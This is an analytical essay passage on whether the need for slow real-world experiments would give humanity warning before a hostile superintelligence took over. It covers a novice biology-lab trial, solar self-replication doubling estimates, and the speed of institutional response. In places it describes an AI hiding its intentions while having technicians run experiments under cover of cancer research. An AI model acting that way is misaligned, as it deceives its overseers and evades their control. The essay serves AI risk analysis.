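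Christiano argues that people should expect some warning, because developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, and this training works against any system that hides what it can do. By the time an AI can develop nanotechnology, people will already have seen one do something slightly less impressive. However, people also need warning about an AI's intentions, which it could conceal even while showing everything it can do.

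An AI might also get the data it needs from experiments that look harmless. One commenter on *Contra EY* imagines it proposing studies that greatly benefit humanity and happen to produce that data. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* replies that this wouldn't work, at least in the short run, because most of what the AI would have to learn is specific to nanomachines and couldn't be learned from experiments on something else.

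That answer holds only if nobody wants nanomachines. Suppose a company hopes to treat cancer with them and puts an AI in charge of the research. The AI could openly ask for the experiments it needed. Technicians would carry them out and managers would welcome the progress, so the AI would have to hide only what it planned to do with the results.

Sokolsky's proposal to watch how AI deals with the physical world could still help. A government could require independent experts to understand each experiment before anyone ran it, and laboratories could refuse dangerous materials to every customer, human or not. These measures would work best where the danger is visible in the materials or equipment, and less well where the same machine could repair tissue or destroy it. They would also slow useful research, so competing companies would have a strong reason to avoid them.

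### A trial with 153 beginners

An AI that relies on people to run its experiments needs people who can do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether chatbots help beginners do such work. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. They told the participants what to achieve but not how, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models.

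The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. AI users did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and a larger share of them reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

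The same models had scored very well on written biology tests, so the trial shows that such scores can overstate how much a chatbot helps someone doing laboratory work. Some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. During the trial, the AI users came to think less of the help they were getting, while those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

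But the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial is even weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and wrong materials. Those mistakes reflect a lack of knowledge rather than manual skill, and a superintelligence would presumably make far fewer of them. It could also watch people through a camera and correct them as they worked, whereas 40% of the AI users in the trial never showed the models a picture. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that AI could do. The trial does suggest that somebody has to supply practical skill, but a superintelligence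 could get it from trained staff or capable robots instead of beginners.

### How long each technology would take

In the argument over *Contra EY*, one side said thirty years and the other said one, but neither had calculated how long any particular technology would take. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) complains that almost nobody does this. Researchers have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but not about how hard it would be to build the things they expect from it, such as nanotechnology or swarms of solar collectors around the Sun. Epoch proposes choosing one technology and defining it exactly, stating what the AI can do, how many copies there are and what equipment they control, and then estimating how long they would need. It also proposes repeating the estimate under different assumptions, such as AIs that work at human speed and AIs that work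 a hundred times as fast.

Many people use economic growth as a substitute for such estimates. Epoch AI considers it a poor one because you can't tell from growth which technologies exist. If AI made the world economy a hundred times as large, nobody could tell from that number whether AI could also build nanotechnology or biological weapons. Measured growth could fall during what anyone would call an explosion. Others point out that a population of fruit flies can double within days. This shows that physical things can multiply very fast, but it is weak evidence that an economy run by AI would.

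Epoch knows of only one public example of the work it wants, *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, by Damon Binder, a physicist who works on biosecurity at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder (2026) estimates how quickly a solar power system could produce the energy needed to build a copy of itself. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, it takes ten days to produce the energy used to make it. A system that takes time T to do this can't grow at a rate faster than 1/T, so it can't double in less than about 0.69 × T, or seven days in this example.

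Present solar farms need a year or more to repay their energy, partly because they are built to last for 25 years outdoors. Binder designs a much lighter system that lasts for one year. With storage for the night and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, it repays its energy in 10.4 days. The factories that make it take energy to build too, and the faster the system grows, the less time each factory has to repay its share. In Binder's model, the daily growth rate g therefore has to satisfy

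g × (10.4 + 154 × g) = 1.

The solution is g ≈ 0.054, which means doubling every 13 days. Including construction and processing time raises this to 16 days. Even with long transport delays, all of Binder's designs double within about ten days to a month. Starting from a capacity equal to the world's present energy use, eight or nine doublings would cover all the land on Earth, although reserves of some elements would run out well before that.

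The calculation assumes abundant robot labour, decades of engineering advances and a kind of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Binder also warns that robots and computer chips, which have longer supply chains, may be harder to multiply than solar panels. His main result for an entire automated economy, in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, is much slower, at roughly one doubling a year. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that such analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

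If Binder is roughly right, a shortage of energy would not keep a hostile AI dependent on people for decades once it had enough robots. But he calculates only how fast a finished design could spread, not how long it would take to develop. For example, the cells would have to survive a year outdoors, and testing that could take a year unless engineers found a reliable way to speed up the test, or built the system without testing it first and replaced whatever broke.

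Some people will object that the future is too uncertain for this kind of work. Epoch replies that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket got to space. Epoch admits that it chose a prediction that turned out to be right. Another objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would think of. Epoch suggests working out what a billion AIs could do if each was only as good as the best human experts. If they could develop nanotechnology in three years, a billion cleverer AIs could too.

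This reasoning can reveal a danger but can't rule one out, because it gives an upper limit on how long a superintelligence would need, and relying on slow experiments for safety requires a lower limit. Even if a billion expert AIs needed thirty years, a cleverer system might find a way to do the same work in two. Lower limits do exist, such as the time a cell takes to divide or the number of results needed to tell a thousand hypotheses apart, but the minimum time they imply is often far shorter than the time people would take.

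### Too little time to respond

A delay of several years helps only if people use it. Christiano expects no clear alarm that would convince everybody of the danger, and says the response to Covid-19 made him less confident that humanity would respond well. One commenter on *Contra EY* asked what sign of an impending AI takeover would come early enough to act on. Somebody suggested an AI secretly occupying a large computing centre for several days, but didn't think even that would settle the matter.

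The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that institutions could fail even if the change took a decade. They think it more likely than not that AI will deliver a century of technological progress in ten years or less. They accept that experiments will hold back some fields, such as drug development and particle physics. But progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and work that relies on simulation could supply most of it. To allow for experiments and equipment, they assume that a century of progress would take ten times the research effort it otherwise would. This factor of ten is a guess, and no amount of effort would shorten a five-year trial, so their forecast is weakest for the fields Kelly had in mind.

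MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a decade by imagining that everything from 1925 to 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925. The first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

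Legislation is slower than crisis management. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024. If technology had been moving ten times as fast, more than thirty years of change would have happened in those 39 months. Even at the ordinary pace, ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, and legislators had to add rules for models like it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that AI advisers could help governments think faster. But officials would still have to understand the advice, decide whether to trust it and get other people to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want some of the work done in advance. For example, countries might agree to share power while none of them knows which will have the strongest AI, but the country that ended up with it would have little reason to agree afterwards.

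Slow experiments could also delay defences more than attacks. Doctors have to show that a new vaccine is safe before they give it to millions of healthy people, but someone who intends harm does not. If AI quickly made new threats possible but could not make trials of new treatments much shorter, the latency that Kelly found reassuring would leave people exposed for longer.
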